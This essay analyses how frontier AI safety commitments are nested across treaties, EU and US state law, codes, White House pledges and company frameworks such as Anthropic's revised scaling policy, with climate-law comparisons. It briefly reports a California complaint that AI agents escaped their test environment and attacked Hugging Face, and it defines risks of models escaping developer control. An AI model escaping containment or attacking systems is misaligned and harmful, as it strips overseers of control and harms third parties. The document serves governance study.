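# Nested binding safety commitments for frontier AI developers: how international, national, sector and company rules are tied together

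## What makes a safety commitment binding, and what makes it nested

Nested binding safety commitments are duties on developers of the most capable AI models, set at four levels: international, national (including states or provinces), sector and company. A broad commitment, made between countries or in national law, governs the rules for an industry, and those rules govern what each company must do. Only parts of this arrangement exist for AI. Since 2023 the European Union and several US states have passed laws for these developers, and the companies have made pledges at summits and at the White House. Most of these commitments developed in parallel, and it is often hard to tell whether one controls another.

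Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety commitments concern a narrow range of very severe harms. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot's bad medical advice to one person falls outside the definition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine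 sets of rules, notes that the EU's list also includes large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.

Developers set out how they handle such risks in a safety framework, a document stating which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. A typical entry might commit the company to hold back a model that can help a novice build a biological weapon until certain filters and security measures are in place. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework. The large developers began writing these documents before any law required them.

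Lawmakers also need a way to pick out the models that matter, and most have chosen a compute threshold: a number of arithmetic operations used in training, above which duties begin. California's threshold is 10^26 operations. The figure is a total and has nothing to do with speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach it, and 10,000 such chips would need a little under four months. A common estimate of training compute for a language model is

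C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of word fragments in the training data. By that estimate a model with one trillion parameters crosses California's line after about 17 trillion fragments. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

A developer can work out training compute before training starts, but it is only a proxy for danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones. The EU sets its threshold for the heaviest duties ten times lower, at 10^25, and lets its AI Office designate smaller models as well. Using estimates from May 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counts three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between the two thresholds, though outsiders can estimate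 compute for only some models. Several US laws add a test of company size, which in SB 53 is annual revenue above $500 million.

### From private policy to treaty

A commitment is binding if its breach lets someone other than the promisor impose a consequence. Binding commitments can still differ widely, mostly in how many other people would have to agree before the promisor could drop the promise.

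Nobody can compel a developer to follow a private policy. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software, and gave access only to vetted organisations. As CSIS observes, this was consistent with a pledge leading developers made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, but no authority could have compelled the decision, and another company might have decided differently.

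Making a pledge public adds witnesses, so a company that broke its word would suffer some embarrassment. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, promising internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it created no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump called it "morally binding". The companies later agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The Accord is not binding on its own terms, because it gives nobody the authority to impose any penalty beyond embarrassment.

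Such a pledge can still become binding through the general law against deceiving consumers. Four days after seven companies made safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could enforce them. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, whether it made the promise in a blog post or in its terms of service. It had already brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes for transferring European data to the United States. Hedged wording does not fully protect a company, because the agency looks at the overall impression a statement leaves on a reasonable consumer.

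Wording still affects how easily a commitment can be enforced. According to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the Accord's signatories agreed to hire an auditor by the end of December, but would only "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. An enforcer would have much clearer evidence of a breach if a signatory failed to hire an auditor than if its board committee failed to hold the review.

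Enforcers' priorities also change. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the FTC has moved away from broad theories that treat AI tools as a problem in themselves and now concentrates on concrete misrepresentations. US states have nearly identical powers, and California has tried to use its own. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (November 2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, but that in July agents running on such models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major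 AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards.

Even if the state wins, companies can still protect themselves from deception law by promising less, however strictly it is enforced. The law penalises the gap between what a company promised and what it did.

A code of practice works differently because a statute backs it. Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, but they must comply with the EU's AI Act either way. Signing and following the code gives them a ready way to show regulators that they comply. A developer that refuses to sign, or later leaves the code, must show this another way.

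A company cannot withdraw from a statutory duty unless it leaves the law's reach. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Only legislators can remove that duty, but a company can rewrite its own framework if it publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

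Under a licence condition, an activity is unlawful until a regulator allows it, and a company that breaches the condition can lose its permission. AI is already regulated this way in medicine. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use machine learning by early 2025, and that it can order recalls or withdraw an authorisation. After Mythos, the White House briefly considered some form of government review of frontier models before release, but its June 2026 order made participation voluntary.

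A treaty obligation is the hardest for any one party to change alone. The main example in AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. A treaty binds the countries that ratify it, and it normally reaches a developer only once a country has turned it into domestic law. It can also lack inspectors and penalties. A developer may therefore face more pressure from a state attorney general who can seek a modest fine than from a treaty, even though the treaty is harder to change.

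### Three tests for a nest

Whether a commitment is binding is separate from whether it is nested. Two statutes can each carry heavy fines and be unrelated, and a company can have a hierarchy of internal policies that no outsider can enforce. Nesting is a relation between two commitments, and three tests identify it.

The content test is whether the higher commitment limits what the lower one may contain. The answerability test is whether the people bound at the lower level must account to someone at the higher level for keeping their commitment. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, breaks accountability into three parts that make this test more exact: an outside body can observe the conduct, demand a justification for it, and impose consequences if the justification fails. The change test is whether amending the higher commitment forces the lower one to be amended too.

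The EU's rules for frontier models pass all three. The AI Act puts four broad duties on the developers of the largest models (evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity). The code sets out measures for meeting those duties, and a signatory's safety framework must include them. The European Commission can demand information and impose fines. Decisions at the EU level also change what a company must do. If the AI Office designates a smaller model as a systemic risk, its developer becomes subject to the heavier duties.

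SB 53 and the company frameworks under it are more loosely nested. The law easily meets the answerability test, because a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. It is less demanding about content, listing ten subjects that a framework must address but letting the company choose most of the thresholds and safeguards.

California's law and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act merely coexist. They bind many of the same companies, but both are state laws, neither limits the other, and neither state's officials answer to the other's. California generally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives 72 hours, so a report filed on the tenth day could comply with California's law and violate New York's.

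The change test needs care here because the two laws influenced each other. CSIS found that New York's legislators moved their final text towards California's, including its compute and revenue criteria, once SB 53 had become the benchmark. It attributes the broader similarity among frontier AI rules to a small circle of companies, experts and civil society groups that helped draft many of them. New York imitated California by choice and could stop at any time, whereas the lower level in a nest has to follow the higher one.

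A company pledge made directly to a government has a government at the top and companies underneath, but that alone does not make it nested. The White House commitments of 2023 had this structure and fail all three tests. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recounts that fifteen companies eventually accepted eight commitments on product safety, security and public trust, which they intended to follow until regulation on the same issues came into force. No law set the content, and the companies agreed only to what they were willing to accept. The White House had no power to penalise a breach. When a new administration took office in January 2025, no company had to revise a policy as a result.

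The 2026 Accord has a similar gap, because none of its layers of control sits above the company's board. The four layers, from monitoring of the models up to a committee of the board, can look nested, but they all belong to the company or, in the auditor's case, work under contract to it.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom brought the idea of nesting into the study of institutions. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she examined communities that had managed shared water, forests and fisheries for generations, and identified eight features of the ones that lasted. The eighth applied to larger systems, where people organised use, monitoring, enforcement and the settling of disputes in layers of "nested enterprises". Spanish farmers who shared a small canal, for example, managed it themselves and belonged to wider bodies that managed the main canal and the river. Ostrom argued that a side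 canal has different problems from the river, and that a system with rules at only one level is incomplete and may not endure. She also described rules as nested, because every set of rules sits inside another that determines how people may change it. The content and change tests come close to this second idea.

The analogy with AI is weaker on accountability. Like Ostrom's irrigators, frontier developers write many of their own rules. But the irrigators ran short of water themselves when their rules failed, while most of the people an AI catastrophe would hurt don't work for the developers. This makes an outside authority more important for AI than it was for irrigation.

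### Two senses of "sector"

"Sectoral" AI rules can mean rules for the AI model industry itself, such as the EU's code for companies that train models, or rules for industries that use AI, such as banking or medicine. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, meant industries that use AI when he spoke in favour of regulating sector by sector, as MeriTalk reported from the New Delhi AI summit. Rost uses the word the same way in classing the FDA's device regime as sectoral regulation.

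Whom a sector rule binds depends on which sector it covers. A rule for the AI model industry binds frontier developers directly, while a rule for banks binds the banks and may affect the developer that supplies the model only through a contract, or not at all. A politician can therefore support strict rules for sectors such as banking and oppose every duty on model developers without inconsistency.

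By December 2026 the main instruments stood as follows. EU law counts as national because it applies directly inside the member states.

| Instrument | Level | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | International | Treaty obligation for states that ratify |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Company, to governments | Public pledge |
| EU AI Act | National (EU-wide) | Statutory duty |
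| EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models | Sector (AI model industry) | Code that helps prove compliance |
| California SB 53 | National (state) | Statutory duty |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | National (state) | Statutory duty from January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | National (US federal) | None: discussion draft of June 2026 |
| FDA authorisation of AI medical devices | Sector (industry that uses AI) | Licence condition |
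| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Company, to the US government | Public pledge |
| Developers' safety frameworks | Company | Private policy, except where a statute requires compliance |

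## The argument for tying the levels together

The case for nesting safety commitments, instead of leaving them separate, rests on four premises:

1. A company under competition cannot reliably bind itself.
2. A statute cannot hold the technical detail.
3. A higher level can hold a lower one to its word.
4. People at the lower levels can revise the detail quickly without loosening the goal.

If companies cannot bind themselves and legislatures cannot write the detailed rules, neither is enough alone. Nesting company commitments within law would still fail if regulators could not tell whether a company had kept its commitments, or if the company could lower its targets whenever they became inconvenient.

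### Why promises give way under competition

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep a safeguard that delays release, such as a month of testing. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one skips it, that developer reaches the market first and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both skip it, neither gains a lead, both run a higher risk of an accident, and each gets 2. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

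| | B keeps the safeguard | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the safeguard | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A skips it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains one point by skipping the safeguard. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps it, and 2 instead of 1 if B doesn't. B faces the same choice, so both skip it and get 2, although each would get 3 if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

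Now add an enforcer who detects a skipped safeguard with probability p and imposes a penalty F, measured in the same units. Skipping pays 4 − pF on average if the other developer keeps the safeguard, and 2 − pF if the other skips it. Keeping it is the better choice in both cases when

3 > 4 − pF and 1 > 2 − pF

Both conditions simplify to pF > 1. An enforcer who catches one breach in four needs a penalty above 4, more than the whole payoff from skipping alone, while one who catches nine in ten needs a penalty only a little above 1.1. The expected fine therefore has to exceed what the developer gains by skipping. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which the state's heavier duties begin.

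A developer might also escape the dilemma without an enforcer, by promising to keep the safeguard for as long as its rival does. If B believes A's promise, B can get only 3 (if both keep it) or 2 (if both skip it), so B keeps it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes promises of this kind. Such promises work only if A can see what B is doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack that information.

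The same game applies between states. Each government decides whether to make its own companies keep the safeguard, and a government that waives the rule gives its companies a head start. National penalties cannot solve this, because the government that would impose them is the one tempted to drop them. This is the main reason for an international level. But no authority stands above governments, so they have to detect and punish each other's breaches, for example by restricting trade. Punishing a partner usually also harms the government that does it, so the expected penalty may be lower between states than within one. Anthropic's policy recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom.

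### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set capability thresholds and committed the company to pause training or delay release if it could not put matching safeguards in place. On February 24, 2026, the company replaced it with version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, reports that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment and moved protection against model theft by state-level attackers from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. The company kept the safeguards it already had, such as filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

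In return, Anthropic promised more openness. It now publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over its competitors but cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have contained the risk but it has not yet matched them.

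Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Even a long laboratory trial left the question open, and stronger models exist by the time such trials finish. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that stopping the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

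These reasons rested on the logic of the two-developer game. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

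Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts more weight on flaws in the old policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Meeting the matching security standard in that time would have meant pausing, possibly for years. He felt enormous pressure inside the company to find that its models had not crossed a threshold, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable judgments. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he is not a neutral source, but his admission about the pressure does not flatter the company.

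Karnofsky also denies that today's race is a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. To model his view, suppose B gets 3 points when both skip the safeguard and only 2 when both keep it. A's conditional promise then fails, because B prefers that both skip. A penalty can still work, but pF must exceed 2, because B now gains two points by skipping, whatever A does. If Karnofsky is right, companies are less likely to coordinate voluntarily and need an outside enforcer more. B would also have more reason to lobby against creating one.

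Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the old policy later. He argues, however, that people had relied on the promise, and that withdrawing it makes future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. He quotes Oliver Habryka, another critic, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the company could not back out of the policy. But the policy's second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer honesty to a commitment it would not have kept. But they worry that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks will weaken theirs without becoming more open.

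This is only partial evidence that competition stops companies from keeping their promises. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen when it acted. It also benefits from the idea that no company can act alone, since the idea excuses it from doing so. And it did keep some promises that were hard to keep. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making the models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, which took work from many parts of the company. A company can apparently bind itself to safeguards that don't threaten its competitive position. It is less clear that it can keep promises that would make it fall behind its competitors, and those matter more as models become more dangerous.

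### Who should write the detail

A legislature could try to remove the temptation by writing the safeguards into law, but it would need to know which ones to require and in how much detail. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) offer a method for deciding how specific a law should be in *From Principles to Rules*. Their scale runs from principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, to rules that prescribe a particular test and protocol. They place each requirement on this scale separately for legislation, agency regulations and voluntary standards.

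Lawmakers using the method first set a limit on how specific the requirement should be. Detailed rules suit cases where experts understand the risk well, it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, and companies need legal certainty. Lawmakers then decide who should fill in the detail, based on who has the expertise and information, who can update the requirement fast enough, whose incentives match the public interest, and whether people at a higher level can oversee the work.

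Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices that the UK government had listed in 2023. They concluded that a law requiring safety frameworks should describe their purpose and main parts but leave the thresholds and tests to developers for now. Legislators, regulators and standards bodies lacked the expertise and inside information to set these details, and would probably update them too slowly. The law could already specify what information developers must report. Overall, they recommended starting with broad principles, closely overseeing how companies apply them, urgently building regulators' expertise, and moving towards detailed rules as good practice emerges.

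Anthropic's history shows how quickly detailed rules can become outdated. Its 2023 policy specified a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the point of danger. By October 2024 it had dropped the figure because its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. If a legislature had copied the 2023 policy into law, developers would have had to give regulators a measurement that Anthropic, at least, did not know how to make. However, a company that would have to obey detailed rules also has a motive to judge them impractical.

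The premise is too strong, because statutes can hold some technical detail. California's law, for example, includes a compute threshold and reporting deadlines. But legislatures struggle with detail that changes every few months or depends on information inside the companies. Schuett and colleagues also leave open whether distrust of companies is a reason to prefer detailed rules or principles. Companies may interpret principles to suit themselves, but they may also game detailed rules, and the paper cites Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as an example.

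A safety case can keep the statute broad without letting developers judge themselves. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer writes it, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a regulator then determines whether the system may go ahead. The reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

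In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer must show that its model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. It argues that the model is not capable enough to do so, and supports this with test results and reports from outside experts who tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. The argument holds only for the stated conditions of release and a limited amount of later improvement, after which the developer must write a new one. Besides following its own safety framework, the developer must explain why doing so makes the model safe.

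Anthropic's biology tests were inconclusive, so the burden of proof would have mattered. A regulator that had to prove the model was dangerous could not have acted on the results. Requiring Anthropic to prove the model was safe would have prevented its release without further safeguards, which Anthropic added voluntarily in May 2025.

Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they work, and some critics say they give false assurance. No one yet knows how to make an adequate safety case for much more dangerous models. A strict regulator would have to refuse such models until someone does, so a legislature that requires safety cases may also be choosing a pause.

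### What would show that the nest works

The EU, California and New York already build their rules on company frameworks, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same approach for China. The existing rules show that lawmakers favor this approach, but not that they can make companies keep their commitments.

Anthropic's experience suggests two difficulties. First, the pressure Karnofsky described arose because the company's own test results could trigger a pause. A legal penalty for crossing a threshold without safeguards would add to that pressure, so someone outside the company needs to check the measurements. Second, a company can choose which of its promises become enforceable. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to help meet its legal duties, and can set more ambitious goals elsewhere.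 It dropped its pause commitment almost two months after California's law took effect.

The best evidence that a higher level can enforce promises would be a case in which a regulator found a breach the company had not reported and imposed a penalty larger than the company's gain, and the company then changed its conduct. Reports filed on time would be much weaker evidence, since a company can meet the deadline and still leave out what matters.

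Companies can change their detailed rules quickly. Anthropic's online version history (2026) and the later changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) together show nine versions in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Some of the recent changes clarified a threshold or strengthened outside review. But Anthropic's board can approve any change to the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the February rewrite removed the pause commitment. Quick revision is safe only if the goal is set in a rule the company cannot change. One could test whether this works by checking whether successive frameworks written under the same law became stricter as models improved, and whether a regulator ever rejected a weaker version.

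### Rival arrangements

Self-regulation has had some success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one, and legislators later borrowed the idea. Karnofsky expects regulators to find it much easier to require what companies already do. But Schuett and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on self-regulation: developers' incentives differ from the public interest, other people bear much of the harm from an accident, and democratic governments should have a say in a technology that could transform society. The last reason would apply even if every company kept its promises.

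One strong regulator could set both the goal and the detailed rules for meeting it, as drug regulators largely do. Companies would then have no looser document to follow instead. But the regulator would need staff who understood frontier models about as well as the developers do, and its mistakes would affect every company at once. If governments could hire such staff, the case for leaving the detail to companies would be much weaker.

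Liability requires even less technical knowledge from the legislature. Developers decide how careful to be, and courts make them pay for the harm they cause. But a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay at most $100 million, so it has far too little reason to prevent the accident. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, though insurers can also pay only so much and would need some way to judge the risk.

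The strongest alternative to nesting is a set of independent, overlapping regimes. If three regulators each have a 40% chance of detecting a breach, and their failures are unrelated, at least one will detect it 78% of the time. In the two-developer game, the penalty needed to deter skipping then falls from 2.5 to about 1.3. Nested rules don't offer this protection if everyone applying them relies on the same faulty information. But separate laws help only if their enforcers draw on different sources of information. Enforcers who all start from the developer's own framework could all miss a danger that the developer overlooked.

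## Dividing a national target among sectors and companies: what climate law shows

Governments have more practice with nested targets in climate policy than in AI. The UK and Germany both limit national greenhouse gas emissions by law and set targets for particular industries within that limit. The UK also agrees targets with individual companies. Both countries have had trouble making the sector targets effective.

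### The UK: from carbon budget to factory

The Climate Change Act 2008 commits the UK to net zero emissions by 2050. Under the Act the government sets a carbon budget, a cap on the country's total emissions, for each five-year period. The official list, *Carbon budgets*, gives the sixth budget as 965 million tonnes for 2033–37 and the seventh as 535 million for 2038–42, about 87% below 1990 levels. (These figures convert other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.) An independent body, the Climate Change Committee, recommends each figure. Ministers may reject its advice if they explain why, but according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* no government ever has. If the country overshoots a budget, the government must tell Parliament how it will make up the excess later.

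Climate Change Agreements cover about 50 energy-intensive industries and sub-industries, such as ceramics and sawmilling. A trade association first signs an umbrella agreement with the Environment Agency, the regulator that runs the scheme. This agreement sets out the percentage improvement the association has negotiated with ministers. Each company then signs an underlying agreement, which turns the sector's percentage into a target for its own sites.

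Companies join voluntarily, mainly for a discount on the Climate Change Levy, a tax on business energy use. The Environment Agency's *Climate change agreements* (2025) puts the discount at 92% for electricity and 89% for natural gas. Companies are allowed to miss their targets, but doing so costs them money. A company that misses its target can keep the discount by paying a buy-out fee, which in 2024 was £25 for each tonne above the target. The average shortfall that year was 1,257 tonnes, which comes to £31,425. According to the official guidance, *Managing a climate change agreement (CCA)*, a company that refuses to pay the fee loses the discount.

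Companies met the target in 1,473 of the 3,239 agreements (45.5%) for which they reported 2024 results on time, and they paid £40.2 million in buy-out fees. Yet total emissions were 23% below the production-adjusted baseline, although the targets together required only 9.7%. Companies that beat their targets did so by much more than the others fell short. One factory's surplus offsets another's shortfall because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. The wide margin also suggests that some of the targets were easy.

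The Environment Agency does not estimate how much of the improvement the scheme caused. BEIS's *Evaluation of the second Climate Change Agreements scheme* (2020), which the UK business and energy ministry commissioned from outside consultants, found that participating sites used at least 4% less electricity than similar sites paying the full levy. The figure was 11% in industries that qualified because they used a lot of energy and faced foreign competition. But the consultants left out the agreements with the largest shortfalls, about 15% of the total, so they may have overstated the scheme's effect. In their survey, 49% of the participants that had taken action said they would have done exactly the same without the scheme. Companies that struggled with their targets were also more likely to leave the scheme.

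The chain is weakest between the carbon budget and the sector. Ministers and trade associations bargain over the sector percentages, and most company targets limit energy per unit of output, not total energy. A factory that cuts its energy use per tonne of product by 10% while producing 20% more will meet a 10% target but use 8% more energy. Every agreement can therefore be met while the country exceeds its budget. Trade associations also don't have much to lose if their sectors miss their targets. In 2024, 27 of the 50 sectors and sub-sectors missed theirs, and the Environment Agency reports "no direct consequences" for a sector that misses its target.

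### Germany: budgets for ministries

Germany's *Federal Climate Protection Act (KSG)* (2019) divides its national target much more tightly. Emissions must fall by at least 65% from 1990 levels by 2030, and the national limit for that year is 438 million tonnes. Six sector budgets add up to exactly that: 118 million for industry, 108 for energy, 85 for transport, 67 for buildings, 56 for agriculture and 4 for waste. If the country exceeds its limit in one year, the excess comes off the limits for the years remaining until the next target. An excess of 20 million tonnes in 2026 would lower each limit from 2027 to 2030 by 5 million.

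Originally, a ministry was responsible for each sector. If transport exceeded its emissions budget in one year, the transport ministry had to submit an immediate programme to correct this. In 2022 it submitted one that the Council of Experts on Climate Change, an independent panel, found far too weak. Two environmental groups sued, and in autumn 2023 a Berlin court ruled that the government had to produce a proper one. The ministry had still not done so by May 2024, when Flachsland, Edenhofer and Zwar reviewed the episode in *Not a Disaster, but a Missed Opportunity* (Verfassungsblog). They concluded that no authority could force a ministry to act, and that the sector targets had failed because they did little to change ministers' incentives.

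Parliament loosened the mechanism in 2024. The sector budgets remain in the Act, but exceeding one no longer triggers action by itself. The government must now act only if the council finds, two years in a row, that projected emissions for all sectors together will exceed the total allowed for 2021 to 2030. The ministries in charge of the overshooting sectors must then propose measures, and the government must adopt a package within the same calendar year. According to OSW's *Germany waters down its climate protection law* (2024), the change moved responsibility from individual ministries to the government as a whole.

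Defenders of the change can point out that a tonne saved in a power station is as good as a tonne saved on the road, so the government should cut wherever it is cheapest. But the change also slows the government's response. According to the Umweltbundesamt, the federal environment agency, emissions from buildings and transport rose in 2025 by 3.4 and 2.1 million tonnes, almost cancelling the fall in industry. Neither rise obliged a ministry to act. In May 2026 the Council of Experts on Climate Change's review, *Compliance with emissions budget by 2030 not confirmed* (2026), predicted that Germany would exceed its total emissions budget to 2030 by 60 to 100 million tonnes. The government has to respond only if the council reaches the same finding in 2027.

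German courts have enforced the national target against the government but have refused to divide it among companies. Clean Energy Wire's *Court ruling compels German government to decide additional climate action measures* reports that in January 2026 the Federal Administrative Court ordered the government to add measures to its climate programme so that the country can reach the 2030 target. In March the Federal Court of Justice dismissed claims that would have stopped two carmakers, including Mercedes-Benz, from selling new combustion-engine cars from 2030. Morgan Lewis' *German Federal Court of Justice Sets Limits on Private-Law Climate Lawsuits* (2026) explains that the court found no company-specific carbon budget in either the Climate Protection Act or the Paris Agreement, and left any division among companies to the legislature.

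In the UK, a company that misses its target therefore has to pay, though never more than the tax it would otherwise owe. In Germany, the government must act when a target is missed, and a company has a limit only where another law sets one, such as the EU's emissions trading system. A national limit on AI risk would probably also leave developers without individual limits unless the legislature specified each developer's obligations.

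### Splitting a one-in-10,000 risk

Suppose a country tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an AI catastrophe. Its regulator divides this equally among five developers, allowing each an annual risk of 1 in 50,000. If the developers' failures are unrelated, the five risks add up almost exactly to the national figure.

The figure is lenient compared with limits in other industries. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite a survey of regulators' limits on the chance of an accident killing 1,000 people, which ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

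Regulators have split risk limits among hazards before. US rules for rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later merged these into a single limit of 1 in 10,000, close to their sum. But that limit covers one launch, and one operator controls all three hazards. Similarly, US aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour, and UK nuclear rules set limits per plant. Every operator faces the same limit, and total national risk can rise as airlines fly more or utilities build more plants.

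Some proposals for AI also divide risk inside one organisation. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a developer's risk tolerance as a budget to be divided among different capabilities, so a company focusing on coding might allot more of it to cyberattacks. *CENTRY* (2026) adds up separate budgets for a system's data, hardware and models. In both cases one organisation can move risk from one category to another, but nobody can do this across five competing developers.

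If a sixth developer also received 1 in 50,000, the national risk would rise to 1.2 in 10,000. To bring it back to 1 in 10,000, the regulator would have to cut every share to 1 in 60,000, so the first five developers would have to become safer because a competitor had appeared. A company could also double its allowance by splitting into two companies.

Climate policy has two ways around this. Under emissions trading, a new factory buys permits from existing ones, so the total stays fixed. Under the UK agreements, the statutory guidance *Climate Change Agreements* (2026) gives a new site its sector's percentage target. The other sites' targets don't change, because the scheme does not fix a total. Developers could in theory trade permits for risk, but a regulator would have to measure the risk being traded.

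Shared causes of failure create a different problem. Suppose all five developers rely on the same safety test, and it misses a danger that makes every model ten times riskier than it appears. All five would report that they were within their limits, but the true national risk would be about 1 in 1,000. If the developers count a shared danger correctly, the chance of at least one catastrophe is lower than the sum of their shares, because their failures tend to coincide. But simultaneous failures might do far more damage.

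It may not be possible to say how much risk each developer adds. If any one of the five models would give a terrorist group the help it needs, and access to more than one makes no difference, each developer could truthfully argue that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, since the other four would remain. Their individual contributions would all be zero, although together they had created the whole risk. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if developers take into account the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

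This problem already affects company policies. As Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, OpenAI, under its framework, considers what other companies do when it assesses the risk its own models add. Google DeepMind concedes in its framework that its measures will protect society only if other developers provide similar protection.

Even a well-defined share would be almost impossible to check against experience. If the true chance of a catastrophe is p per developer-year, the chance of seeing none in n developer-years is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than p, a regulator needs enough quiet years to bring that chance down to 5%:

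(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / p

The statistical rule of three estimates how long developers must operate without an incident to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below a given level. For a risk of 1 in 50,000 per developer per year, this takes about 150,000 developer-years, or 30,000 years for five developers. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but developers replace their models every few months.

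Engineers usually get around such numbers by estimating the steps of an accident separately. If a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails independently one time in 40, the combined chance is 1 in 64,000. Testers could support each 1-in-40 estimate with about 120 trials without a failure. But the combined figure is only right if the safeguards are independent. If one trick defeats all three, and attackers find it one time in 1,000, the risk is at least 1 in 1,000.

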